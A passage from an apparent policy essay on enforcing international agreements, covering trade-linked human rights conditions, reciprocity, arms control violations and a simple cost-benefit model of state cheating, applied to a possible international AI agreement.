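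Informal enforcement may explain why trade treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. A government that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even if the treaty includes no penalties. So the study moderately supports the idea that consequences matter, but it doesn't show that adding a penalty clause to a human rights treaty would reduce torture.

### Trade agreements with human rights conditions

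Some trade agreements let one party suspend benefits if another abuses its own people. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton compared these with agreements that only mention human rights, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. Governments that joined agreements with enforceable conditions tended to become less repressive. She found no consistent improvement under agreements with softer wording or under ordinary human rights treaties.

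The conditions had a limited effect in Togo. The European Union had suspended most of its cooperation with the country in 1993. In 2004 Togo's government made 22 promises about democracy and human rights to get it back, and soon abolished prison sentences for defamation. But when the president died the following year and his son took over, the security forces and their allies killed hundreds of people. The government had been willing to change its press law for money, but not to risk losing power.

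Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt disputed Hafner-Burton's result in 2013. They argued that governments accept strict conditions when they already expect to meet them. Once they allowed for this, they found that the conditions had no clear effect on repression. This is the same dispute as the one over the IMF's payment rules, and just as hard to settle.

Moonhawk Kim suggested in 2012 that countries likely to get a trade agreement with the United States improved their labour rights *before* signing, apparently to make themselves more attractive partners. If so, a study that only measures changes after signing misses much of the benefit, and offering access to a valuable market as a reward for joining may do more good than threatening to withdraw it afterwards.

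Conditions probably help when the benefits are large and the abuses aren't central to keeping the government in power. Outside governments also have to be willing to use them, but suspending trade hurts their own companies, and they gain little if a foreign prison improves.

### Reciprocity

When a government breaks the trade rules themselves, its partners have a much better reason to act, and they can respond by treating it the same way. This reciprocity gives each side a reason to comply for as long as it wants the other to comply.

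Reciprocity makes no sense as a response to torture, because a government can't punish another for torturing its prisoners by torturing its own. A breach of an AI agreement, however, could directly threaten the other country. If China secretly trained a model that could break into American power stations, the United States would have an urgent reason to respond, and China would have the same reason if the United States cheated.

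But answering a violation in kind can destroy an agreement. The 1987 treaty that sent American inspectors to Votkinsk banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. After five years of argument the United States left the treaty, and about two weeks later it tested a missile of the kind the treaty had banned. The United States and its allies lost the treaty's protection along with Russia.

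### A simple model of cheating

Ignoring everything except costs and benefits, a government will cheat if:

gain from cheating > chance of detection × cost imposed after detection

Suppose a government would gain 10 units by cheating. The table gives the expected penalty, which must be above 10 to deter it.

| Cost if caught | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
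| 30 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

In the top row, better detection makes almost no difference. A government certain to be caught would still cheat, because it would gain 10 units and lose 1. Most human rights treaties are close to this row, at least for governments that face no pressure at home. In the middle row, better inspectors can change the government's decision, and in the bottom row, even fairly poor inspectors are enough to deter cheating.

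A penalty deters a government only to the extent that the government expects the other parties to impose it. If a treaty threatens a penalty of 100 and there is a one-in-ten chance that they will impose it, the expected penalty is 10, even if a violation is certain to be detected.

Detection also has to come early enough. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that a high chance of discovery can deter a violation even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. That works if the other parties can stop the project or protect themselves in time. With late detection, the condition for cheating becomes:

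gain × (1 − chance of detection in time) > chance of detection at any time × cost

Suppose a forbidden training run takes a month and the finished model is worth 100 units to the government that trains it. The penalty is 60 units, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the run in any month, including after it has finished. They have a 93% chance of finding it within a year, but only a 20% chance of finding it before it finishes. The government will cheat, because it can expect to keep 80 units of gain and lose about 56 in penalties.

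If the monthly chance of detection were 60%, the government would expect to keep only 40 units and would almost certainly incur the 60-unit penalty, so it would comply. If inspectors could find the run only after it had finished, even certain detection wouldn't deter the government.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 arms control treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet Union at first denied breaking the treaty. The United States refused to conclude a new nuclear arms treaty until the radar was gone, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. This took six years, but the Soviet Union gained nothing from the radar because it never came into use.

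In 1992 international inspectors discovered discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions since then have imposed heavy costs without getting it to give up its weapons. Other governments had fourteen years' warning before the test, but they didn't find a response that was strong enough to stop North Korea and that they were willing to carry out, partly because a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery.

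### What the model leaves out

Nobody can put reliable numbers on these gains and costs, so the model is useful only for seeing which changes matter. It also treats a government as one careful decision-maker, but the army may want to cheat while the finance ministry worries about sanctions, and either may misjudge the inspectors. Some of the costs may come from a country's own courts or voters.

The gain from cheating isn't fixed, either, because a government that believes its rival is already cheating will think it has much more to lose by complying. Good monitoring could therefore prevent violations even without penalties, by showing each side that the other is complying. The model leaves out this benefit, which may be one of the most important for AI agreements.

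False accusations also weaken deterrence. If inspectors detect 60% of cheating governments but also accuse 20% of honest ones, and the penalty is the same for both, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points. A penalty of 30 then deters only as much as a penalty of 12 that every cheating government and no honest one receives.

Finally, violations in the model are deliberate. But a government that doesn't know what a company is doing can't weigh the pros and cons of that company's training run. A penalty might still lead it to supervise its companies better, but so might assistance with inspections, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend.

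### How an AI agreement could be enforced

No one has tested enforcement on an international AI agreement, so these predictions are inferences from the model and from other treaties. Outside enforcement could well be stronger than for human rights, because governments imposing penalties would be protecting themselves. Having few members might also help. The 2022 analysis linked smaller negotiating groups to larger effects, although small groups may contain governments that already agree.

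The United States and China can hurt each other through trade. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 China tightened its controls on rare earths, which many industries need. But a penalty already in place can't deter a new violation. If Washington wanted to use chips to enforce an AI agreement, it could relax some of the restrictions when China joined and restore them if China cheated. China would then have something to lose, but it would keep the chips it had already bought and could use them to cheat.

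This threat, like an AI version of the FATF's grey list, would work best on smaller countries that import their chips. Hoffman and colleagues noted a similar limit when they considered using trade bans to fight drug-resistant infections. They also warned that sanctions can do the most harm to the most vulnerable people, who may have had no say in their government's decision.

Governments would have to agree on the penalties in advance, because arguing about them afterwards could take longer than a training run. The WTO's automatic procedure is one model, but a powerful member can weaken its enforcement. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so the body could no longer hear new cases after December 2019. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing.

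An AI agreement could use both approaches by requiring work at a suspicious site to stop while the parties investigated. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, pausing 10,000 of them for a week would cost about $3.4 million. The pause would delay a guilty company's model, and an innocent company could be compensated for its losses. The parties could then clarify the rule if it had been unclear, or move on to penalties if the violation was deliberate.

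If one government secretly trained a forbidden model, its rival's most obvious retaliation would be to abandon the limit and train an even more powerful one, but this would also be the most dangerous. Suppose each such model adds two percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. Retaliating would then raise the added risk from two points to four for both countries.

A government that took the risk seriously might therefore hesitate to retaliate in this way, and a cheat might count on that. But the government might also race ahead out of fear, even if that would leave both countries worse off. Penalties on chips, trade or investment would be safer, and as Downs and colleagues showed, a penalty doesn't have to resemble the violation to deter it.
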